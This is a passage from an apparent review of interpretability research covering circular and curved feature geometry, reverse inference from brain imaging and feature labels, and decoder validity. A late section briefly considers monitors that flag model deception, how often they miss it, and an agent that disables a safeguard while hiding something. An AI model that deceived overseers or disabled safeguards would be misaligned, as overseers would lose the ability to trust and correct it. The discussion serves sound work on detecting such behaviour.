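A flat cloud of points can come from separate features rather than a single two-dimensional one. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two features that vary independently, and dog breeds could be many features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups by how little they resembled either case, and the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not explain why they found so few other groups that made sense.

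They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers replaced the starting day's position on it with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so these models get the starting day from the plane of the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

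### How Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line

The most detailed study of a curve in a language model concerns text with a fixed line width. Suppose lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before it. The model has to compute this from tokens that carry no explicit character counts.

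In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

The model first counts the characters in the current line. Five attention heads in the first layer do much of this counting, each collecting information from earlier tokens in its own way. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. How far the attention has shifted indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies this number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Together the five heads predict the character count with an R²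 of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after these layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions, which hold 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not by itself show that the model stores the count along a single direction. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would require some very long vectors, whereas a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length.

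In the second step, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each line-break token. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Some heads, called boundary heads, rotate the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues call this rotation twisting. It makes the heads attend strongly to the line break when the end of the line is near.

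A simplified curve made of two circles shows how this works. Each additional character moves a point 2 degrees around the first circle and 15 degrees around the second. If a head rotates the count forward by eight characters, the count moves 16 degrees around the first circle and 120 around the second. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width, which measures how closely they match.

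| Characters remaining | First circle | Second circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | −1.00 | −0.04 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The match is perfect when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored the count and width as single numbers, multiplying 42 by 50 would not show how close they are. The slow circle alone barely distinguishes 8 from 20. The fast circle, which corresponds to the ripples in the real curve, makes the match more precise, but it also produces an echo at 32, after a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found fainter echoes in the real model, which have little effect because the softmax function that converts dot products into attention favours the largest one.

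A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve that represents the number of characters remaining.

The last step is to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished places where a line break came next from other places with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance). Some errors arise because the model has to predict the next word.

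To test this account, the researchers removed the six-dimensional count subspace. This did much more damage than removing random subspaces of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. This changed the model's line-break prediction, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

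They also used the account to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly related to code. Strings that diverted the heads more also tended to change the prediction more.

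These tests support different parts of the account. The "@@" result is good evidence about the counting heads, since few people would have guessed it from the model's behaviour. The replacement experiment shows that the model uses the subspace. But all the substituted averages lie on the curve, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do with points off the curve.

### Replications in open models

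Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe decoded the position within the line.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
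|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. In the stronger models, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations form smooth, ordered curves, and different SAE atoms respond most at different positions along the line. But the signal peaks later in the network than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three dimensions already hold 94% to 98% of the variance.

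This confirms that the curve is common, but not that other models use it in the same way, because T-Tech did not test any attention heads or intervene on the activations. With a single line width, the number of characters so far also determines the number remaining, so probing can't show which of the two the model represents. T-Tech also found that the curve turns with a period of about 155 positions in the stronger models, close to the length of a line. PCA tends to turn any smooth sequence into waves that fit the length of the window, so this match needs no special explanation. Wrapping the text at several widths would help with both problems.

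*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines four other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The representations formed curves like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the quantity could be computed from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions, the representations had more dimensions or no clear order. This can't be a general rule, because the character count in Haiku forms a curve even though it requires adding up many tokens.

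Bassi and Tomar report that twisting also varied. For indentation, it was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models, and the heads responsible preserved the order of the values. Qwen's twisting heads for numbers mostly did not preserve order. Removing the directions that contained a curve lowered a probe's accuracy much more than removing random directions did, but this mainly confirms that those directions held the information.

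### Shapes that come from word statistics

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same circles and ripples in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, learned only from which words occur near each other. Word embeddings calculate nothing, so one would not expect to find a circle in them if it helped a model to calculate.

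Their theory starts from a table of how strongly each pair of words is associated:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other. M is zero if the two words occur near each other as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. Earlier work had shown that word embeddings learn the main components of this table.

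For any two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, so January and February are about as closely associated as November and December. This makes the components waves, as it does in smooth recordings from the brain. Because January follows December, each wave fits a whole number of times into the year.

Let x be the time of year, running from −1 to 1, and suppose that the association falls off exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by σ. Apart from a common factor, a month's coordinates are then

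a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

The squared amplitude aₙ² gives the relative variance of each pair of coordinates. With σ = 1, the association falls to about 37% over six months, not counting the contributions of neighbouring years, and the first four pairs are:

| Pair | Waves per year | aₙ² | Variance relative to the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.184 | 100% |
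| 2 | 2 | 0.049 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.022 | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.013 | 7% |

(The formula is exact only for a large number of evenly spaced words. With twelve, the second pair has 29% of the first pair's variance.)

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle, and the other pairs add ripples. If January is at x = 0, the coordinate cos(2πx) is 1 in January and July and −1 in April and October. Plotting it as height above the circle gives a saddle. Changing σ alters the size of the ripples but doesn't remove them, because the second pair always has between 25% and 100% of the first pair's variance. The years of history don't form a loop, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

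These predictions closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and the months' associations with them are enough to restore the order. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months brought back the circle, while adding number words did not.

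In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the month analysis on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They found an average cosine of 0.96 between the embeddings and the predicted positions, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, and it correctly predicted how musical chords would be arranged in embeddings learned from 371 Bach chorales.

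So finding a circle of months in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 fits this explanation, since it has the circle but can't do arithmetic with the months. But a model may still use a shape it inherited from its training text, and Karkada and colleagues expect models to do so. Their theory applies less directly to the character count, because no word in the text stands for "42 characters so far". The model has to compute the count before it can represent that count on a curve.

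The same mathematics explains the phantom oscillations in brain recordings. An analyst who takes those oscillations for a real rhythm is wrong about the data, whereas the months really do lie in calendar order in activation space, and later layers could read that order. The doubt is about whether the model uses the circle. Shuffling the labels can't settle that, though it can show that the circle isn't due to chance.

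### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

An SAE describes activations with straight directions, so it has to approximate a curve with several atoms. Gurnee and colleagues found ten atoms for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each active over its own range of counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Place cells divide up a path similarly, since each fires when the animal is at a particular location.

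In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space containing the curve, and the whole group is active for every point. In tiling, each atom covers only one region. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 atoms on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, and varied how many atoms could be active at once. Capture worked best with about four active atoms. With fewer, the SAE split each shape among unrelated groups of atoms. With more, many redundant atoms were active for each point and became less specific, which they call dilution. SAEs trained on language models mostly produced a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling.

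This helps explain why steering with a single atom often works poorly. In the earlier example of a circle of radius 1, the point at 30 degrees has coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5 on the atoms at 0 and 90 degrees. Raising the second coefficient by 1 moves the point to 60 degrees, but at a distance of 1.73 from the centre, far outside the circle. To reach 60 degrees on the circle, an experimenter would have to lower the first coefficient to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.87.

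Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ partly because many tilings fit the same curve equally well. The character-count atoms are an exception, since dictionaries of different sizes divided that curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues think the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the tiling develops. Some atoms still split further and responded only at certain line widths.

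Analysts who read atoms one at a time could easily miss the curve, so they have to group the atoms. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction, but atoms on distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are often active together and which are rarely active together. This recovered the correct groups on the artificial data, and it found both known and new shapes in a language model. They warn that atoms with mixed selectivity make the method unreliable.

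### Is the shape inherited or used?

The easiest test is to plot the same words using ordinary word embeddings. If the shape is already there, as it is for months, its presence in a language model needs no further explanation. The scrambled week that David and Fomin found in Gemma-31B could not have come from word embeddings, because the order of the days existed only in the prompt.

A model may still use a shape that fails a test, so it helps to check whether the shape appears where the computation takes place. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) checked this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The month circle appeared at the word "August" throughout the network. At the end of the prompt, where the model combines the two inputs, the circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer had already emerged at layer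 18.

The model instead adds ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. At layer 18 the model also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September.

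Just 28 of the layer's neurons perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. These 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit of the sum. No circle at this stage has a period of 12.

This changes how we should interpret Engels and colleagues' experiment, although they studied different models. Moving the starting month around its circle changes which month the question is about, so any method of addition would give a different answer. The experiment shows that the model uses the circle to identify the starting month, but not that it adds by moving around the circle.

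Steering along a curve is a more demanding test if the experimenter also tries paths that leave the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

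The result on the straight line shows that the space inside the circle doesn't contain ordinary intermediate answers. The orderly result on the curve is less informative, because the analyst built the curve to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The stretch between the two days is the part that matters, and the analyst filled it in. The team also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the activation is already close to the output.

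Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined those stretches. When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the circle behaved like seven separate states. They then looked for anything the positions between days might represent.

Time of day was the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues also found this shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the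 difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty was another candidate. For the phrase "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one of the two days' directions. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the days also formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

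Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict day names, although a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words. Days are also discrete, so a quantity such as colour or age might fill its curve more evenly. For weekdays, though, the arcs are best treated as a product of the fitted curve, like the shapes that smoothing adds to brain recordings.

An account of how a model uses a shape should also predict which mistakes the model makes, as the account of the counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the effect of "@@". When Llama-3.1-8B adds intervals of up to a year to a month, most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year. If the model added by moving around the month circle, going from December to February would be no harder than going from March to May. Feucht and colleagues also looked inside the model on month questions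 that it got wrong. In 63% of their interventions, it had computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but then failed to convert it into the right month.

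## Naming what a feature stands for

Feucht and colleagues knew that their circle stood for months because they had picked the months first and then looked at the activity. Someone who browses a dictionary's atoms, or a model's neurons, starts with the activity and has to find a name for it. Brain-imaging researchers often do this too, and since 2006 they have argued about when it is justified.

### From an active region to a mental process

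An imaging experiment usually starts with a task. The experimenter asks people to read words, for example, and finds the regions that are more active than during a comparison task. This is forward inference, from a mental process to brain activity. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning in the opposite direction, known as reverse inference:

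1. When process P occurs, region R is active.
2. Region R is active now.
3. Therefore process P is occurring.

Inferring process P from activity in R is invalid as a deduction, because other processes may also activate R, just as clouds can be present without rain. The inference would be valid only if R were never active without P.

In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when pups suckled than when the rats received cocaine. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quote a more public claim, based on activity in the insula, that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him. A letter of protest followed in November 2007.

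Activity in the insula is a poor sign of disgust because so much else activates it. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) lists studies that link the front part of the insula to pain, awareness of the body's internal state, error monitoring, sustained attention and the processing of speech sounds.

### How much an activation is worth

Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

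P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the process is occurring, once we know that the region is active, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

This ratio, the Bayes factor, is large only if the region is selective, meaning that it is active much more often when the process is occurring than when it is not.

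Researchers often infer language processing from activity in Broca's area. Poldrack estimated the Bayes factor for this inference using the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He placed a cube 20 millimetres wide on a part of the left frontal lobe known to respond to language and counted how often each kind of comparison showed activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
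|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 19.1/8.5, or about 2.3. If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

The starting probability is also usually lower than even, because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task was not designed to engage. If it is 0.1, the activity raises it only to 0.2. In the database itself, 199 of the 365 comparisons that activated the region did not involve language, so guessing "language" each time would have been wrong more often than right.

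The Bayes factor also depended on the size of the region, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack warned that the database sorted experiments into very coarse categories. A memory task in which people silently repeat a list of words might count as "not language", which would make the region look less selective than it is.

### Bigger databases and best explanations

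One response was to measure selectivity across far more studies. Neurosynth, which Yarkoni and others introduced in 2011, automatically extracts the coordinates of reported activations and the terms used in each paper. By 2016 it covered over 10,000 studies. A user can ask how often studies that mention pain report activity at a given location (the forward question), or how often studies that report activity there mention pain (the reverse question).

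A brain region can be active in many tasks but specifically associated with only a few mental processes. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a study by Chang and others in which nearly every kind of task activated the front of the insula, but the processes most specifically associated with it were task switching and response inhibition. The program improves on a researcher's memory of the literature, but it can't reliably tell whether blood flow rose or fell, and a word in a paper is only a rough guide to the participants' mental processes.

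Another response was to train classifiers on whole patterns of brain activity. In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function*, classifiers identified mental states with 80% accuracy in people they had not been trained on, compared with 13% by chance. Poldrack and Yarkoni caution that choosing among a few candidate mental states is much easier than choosing among all possible ones. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* adds that there is little evidence that such classifiers generalise to new laboratories, experimental designs and populations. A narrower claim may be safer, such as that a certain pattern implies letter recognition if the person is known to be reading.

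Philosophers have defended reverse inference as inference to the best explanation, which is how a doctor reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, accept this defence but argue that it doesn't justify any particular inference, so each must be assessed separately. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish weak reverse inference, which suggests a hypothesis to test, from strong reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept one. An old objection to all inference to the best explanation applies to the strong version, because the best explanation considered may be false if nobody thought of the true one.

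### Labels from the strongest activations

Interpretability researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are all about deception, researchers label the feature "deception". When the feature later activates on a new transcript, the label alone doesn't establish that the model was thinking about deceiving someone.

This takes the label well beyond the evidence for it. The analyst saw only the strongest activations, and the new activation may be weak. The new transcript may also be unlike the texts the examples came from. Even if the label describes the text correctly, reading about a swindler doesn't show that the model is planning to swindle anyone.

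Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, how much a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the dataset used to study it. They gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia dataset described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels had characters pulling out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. An analyst who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

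Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the datasets. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and in 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the lists for random directions, so a coherent list did not show that the neuron itself was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and the group found there differs between datasets. The researchers did find directions along which a word's frequency changed steadily, but many of these patterns held only within one dataset.

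The result is limited evidence against recent work on neurons. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the final layer's output, which resemble the columns of the residual stream more than MLP neurons, and the paper studies only one model, which is now old. The narrow collection is still a problem, as the "living room" atom showed when it failed on French texts.

### When the property is rare

If a feature labelled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive texts and 2% of other texts, the Bayes factor is 45. That is strong evidence by the convention under which activity in Broca's area was weak evidence. But if 1 text in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 texts the feature fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only about 4% of its firings come from deceptive texts.

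| Probability beforehand | After activity in Broca's area (language) | After the feature fires (deception) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The first row applies to a researcher who tests the feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts, while the last may apply to a monitor that reads all of a model's ordinary traffic. Coraci and Cevolani (2022), in *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa in neuroscienza*, criticise neuroscientists for routinely assuming that every hypothesis is equally likely beforehand. That assumption blurs the difference between evidence that supports a conclusion and evidence that makes it probable. In the last row, the feature makes deception 43 times as probable, but deception is still unlikely.

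Reading the top-activating texts wouldn't reveal the problem. The 2,088 firings might be distributed like this:

| Activation | Texts | Deceptive texts | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Middle | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Weak | 1,868 | 20 | 1.1% |

The twenty texts that activate the feature most strongly are all deceptive, so the label looks perfect, but those texts are less than 1% of the firings. A monitor that responded only to the strongest activations would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss 80 of the 100 deceptive texts. Including the middle band would catch 70 of them, with about two false alarms for each.

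Requiring a second feature to fire as well can help. If the second feature had the same rates and its false alarms were independent of the first one's, the probability would rise from 4% to 67%. In practice the gain is smaller, because both features might fire on detective stories.

### What automated descriptions miss

A model can have millions of neurons or atoms, so researchers now have other language models write most of the descriptions. A description is a prediction about when the feature fires, so researchers can score it by how well it predicts. Tigges and colleagues test descriptions of neurons in several ways, including detection, on which they reported 95% accuracy. In simulation, a model has to predict activations from the description, and in input synthesis, it has to write new text that will activate the neuron. Another test is to identify which of a neuron's modes is active.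 This helps with neurons like their Colorado neuron, which has a rare mode for tornadoes that a list of the texts that activate it most could easily omit.

A high detection score can be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and a reader uses its description to predict which passages those are. The reader correctly classifies 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. That is an excellent score on a test with equal numbers of both, but in ordinary text the neuron would be silent in about 98% of the passages the reader picked out.

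Some descriptions fail because the describer sees the wrong kind of evidence. T-Tech compared automated descriptions of SAE atoms with what the atoms do, which in this case was to track position along a line. One such atom, in Llama 3.1 8B, was most active about 62 characters into a line. The descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the atoms' role. The excerpts given to the describer show which words are present, but not the character count. Plotting the average activation at each position made the role obvious, but someone had to think of position first. This is the philosophers' objection in practice, because the describer chose the best explanation from a list that left out the right one.

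A description of a neuron's inputs can also be accurate but omit what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, but its automated description covers when it activates and does not include "John".

The sign of the activation also matters here. This neuron's gate, the first factor in the formula for gated MLPs, is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector. An analyst who looked up the words that the vector promotes would get the neuron's effect backwards.

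Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Their account of this neuron describes its effect, so an experiment such as switching the neuron off can directly show whether the account is wrong. The analyst still needs the inputs to learn what activates the neuron.

### Claims about what a model was thinking

Several claims from 2026 depend on names like these, and the evidence for them varies. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They matched small groups of neurons to particular steps, such as finding the state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. This is much stronger evidence than a label alone. It would be stronger still if the same intervention didn't affect questions about the city that don't involve its state, as we should expect if the label is correct.

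*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in text instead of using a fixed list of features. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and the researchers train the two together. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, which is a stricter requirement than sounding plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. A description with the right topic and an invented detail might produce almost as good a reconstruction, and the two models could come to use a phrase in a sense that a human reader wouldn't guess. One could test a detail by changing it and checking whether the reconstructed activation changes.

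Naming features correctly matters most in investigations of misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning may also become a less complete record of their thinking, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

An investigator has one advantage over a monitor, because once an agent has disabled a safeguard, the probability that it was hiding something is far higher than 1 in 1,000. If that probability is 10%, seeing the imaginary deception feature fire would raise it to 83%. But this assumes that the investigator chose the feature beforehand. Suppose a dictionary has 50 atoms with suspicious labels, each of which fires on 2% of innocent transcripts. If they fire independently, at least one will fire on 64% of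 innocent transcripts. Someone who looks through the active atoms after an incident will therefore often find a label that seems to explain it. Running the same search on similar transcripts in which nothing went wrong would show how often this happens.

Even when "deception" is a correct and specific label for a feature, it leaves open whose deception the feature refers to. The feature could be active because the agent is reading a policy about concealment, because it suspects that a user is lying, or because it is about to lie itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists reverse inference among the problems neuroscientists faced, and describes the more general error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Concluding that a model intended to deceive because this feature fired is a clear case of that error.

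Labels are easier to justify as a source of hypotheses, which Calzavarini and Cevolani call the weak use. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A wrong label used this way only wastes some of the auditor's time, because the auditor can prompt the model and see whether the suspected behaviour appears.

### Checking a label

The easiest check is to read texts from the whole range of activations, including weak ones, and report how often the label fits at each level of activation. The readers should not know which texts activated the feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in random sentences and random directions for this reason. Without these controls, the 80% figure would have looked like a success. The texts should come from several sources, including one that resembles the setting where the label will be used.

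Testing a feature's specificity requires deliberately difficult comparison texts. For a deception feature, these would include novels about liars, news reports of fraud, role-play, and honest mistakes. Random web pages are too easy, because almost any feature that responds to stories about people would distinguish deceptive texts from them. The analyst can then report the false-alarm rate for each kind of text, since a single average would depend on the proportion of each kind in the test set.

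The base rate has to come from the setting where someone will act on the label. For something like deception, it is often unknown, but a range is enough to rule out some conclusions. If an event occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases and the feature has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probability of the event when the feature fires is at most about 5%, even if the feature never misses. When the base rate is this low, it makes sense to treat a firing as a reason to read the transcript.

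Inactive atoms need the same care in interpretation. A "deception" atom can stay inactive even when the model is being deceptive, because another atom may have taken over those cases through absorption. The analyst should estimate how often the atom misses known examples of deception before treating its inactivity as reassuring.

Poldrack recommended combining brain scans with behavioural evidence. In a study of moral dilemmas, for example, researchers inferred emotion from activity in several brain regions, and supported this by showing that people took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge. For a language model, the corresponding evidence is the feature's effect on the output. The analyst can record which words the feature promotes, separately for positive and negative activations, and then suppress it on the transcript in question. If the model behaves the same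 way without the feature, the label may still describe something in the text, but it is a poor explanation of what the model did.

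## Testing whether decoded information is used

Even a correct label only describes what the activity contains, and the animal or model may not use that information. Neuroscientists have long faced this problem with decoders, which can find a variable in brain areas that don't seem to need it. They can silence or stimulate part of the brain to test whether the information is used, but the results can also mislead. Both kinds of error also occur in research on language models.

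### What a brain decoder shows

In a typical decoding experiment, people in an fMRI scanner look at stripes tilted left or right. The analyst trains a linear classifier on a brain region's voxel patterns from some runs and tests it on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, researchers often conclude that the region represents orientation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

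The dictum is reasonable because a neuron, like a linear classifier, roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if the classifier can read a variable, a neuron further along could read it too. Ritchie and colleagues accept the resemblance but object that a classifier will exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences that no neuron uses.

Neuroscientists know that cells in the primary visual cortex encode orientation, for example, but a typical voxel is too coarse to separate the columns of cells that prefer different orientations. Classifiers can still decode orientation from voxel responses, and researchers disagree about why. They may rely on uneven sampling of the columns, on biases in how the region maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus.

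Higher decoding accuracy is weak evidence that a region encodes a feature more strongly. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Failure to decode a feature is also weak evidence that a region does not represent it. Single-cell recordings show that some face-selective regions in macaques strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but a classifier could not decode this from fMRI scans of the same regions.

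Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested whether the information a classifier decodes from brain activity is linked to behaviour. If people use the same boundary as the classifier, they should categorise objects far from it faster, because those cases are clearer. The researchers trained classifiers on small clusters of voxels from 15 people, measured each object's distance from the boundary, and correlated the distances with the reaction times of other people who categorised the same pictures.

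| Distinction | Voxels where the classifier beat chance | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first picture set | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate objects only) |
| Animate or inanimate, second picture set | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate objects only) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces only) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

Low statistical power may explain part of the gap. The reaction-time analysis treated each category separately, and the second set had only 27 animate objects. Grootswagers and colleagues caution that a missing correlation does not make the information irrelevant, since the brain may read it in another way or use it for another task. The correlations they did find show that the information is in a suitable format for the decision, but not that the brain uses it. Colourful objects, for instance, might be both easier to classify and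 quicker to recognise.

Ritchie and colleagues add that activity can predict behaviour without representing what the person reports. Activity in the primary visual cortex predicts whether someone perceives a certain visual illusion, but it may do so only because it influences later areas that determine the response.

### Large weights on channels without a signal

Even if the brain uses a decoded variable, the decoder's weights can indicate the wrong location for it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two recording channels. Channel 1 records a signal plus noise such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the noise.

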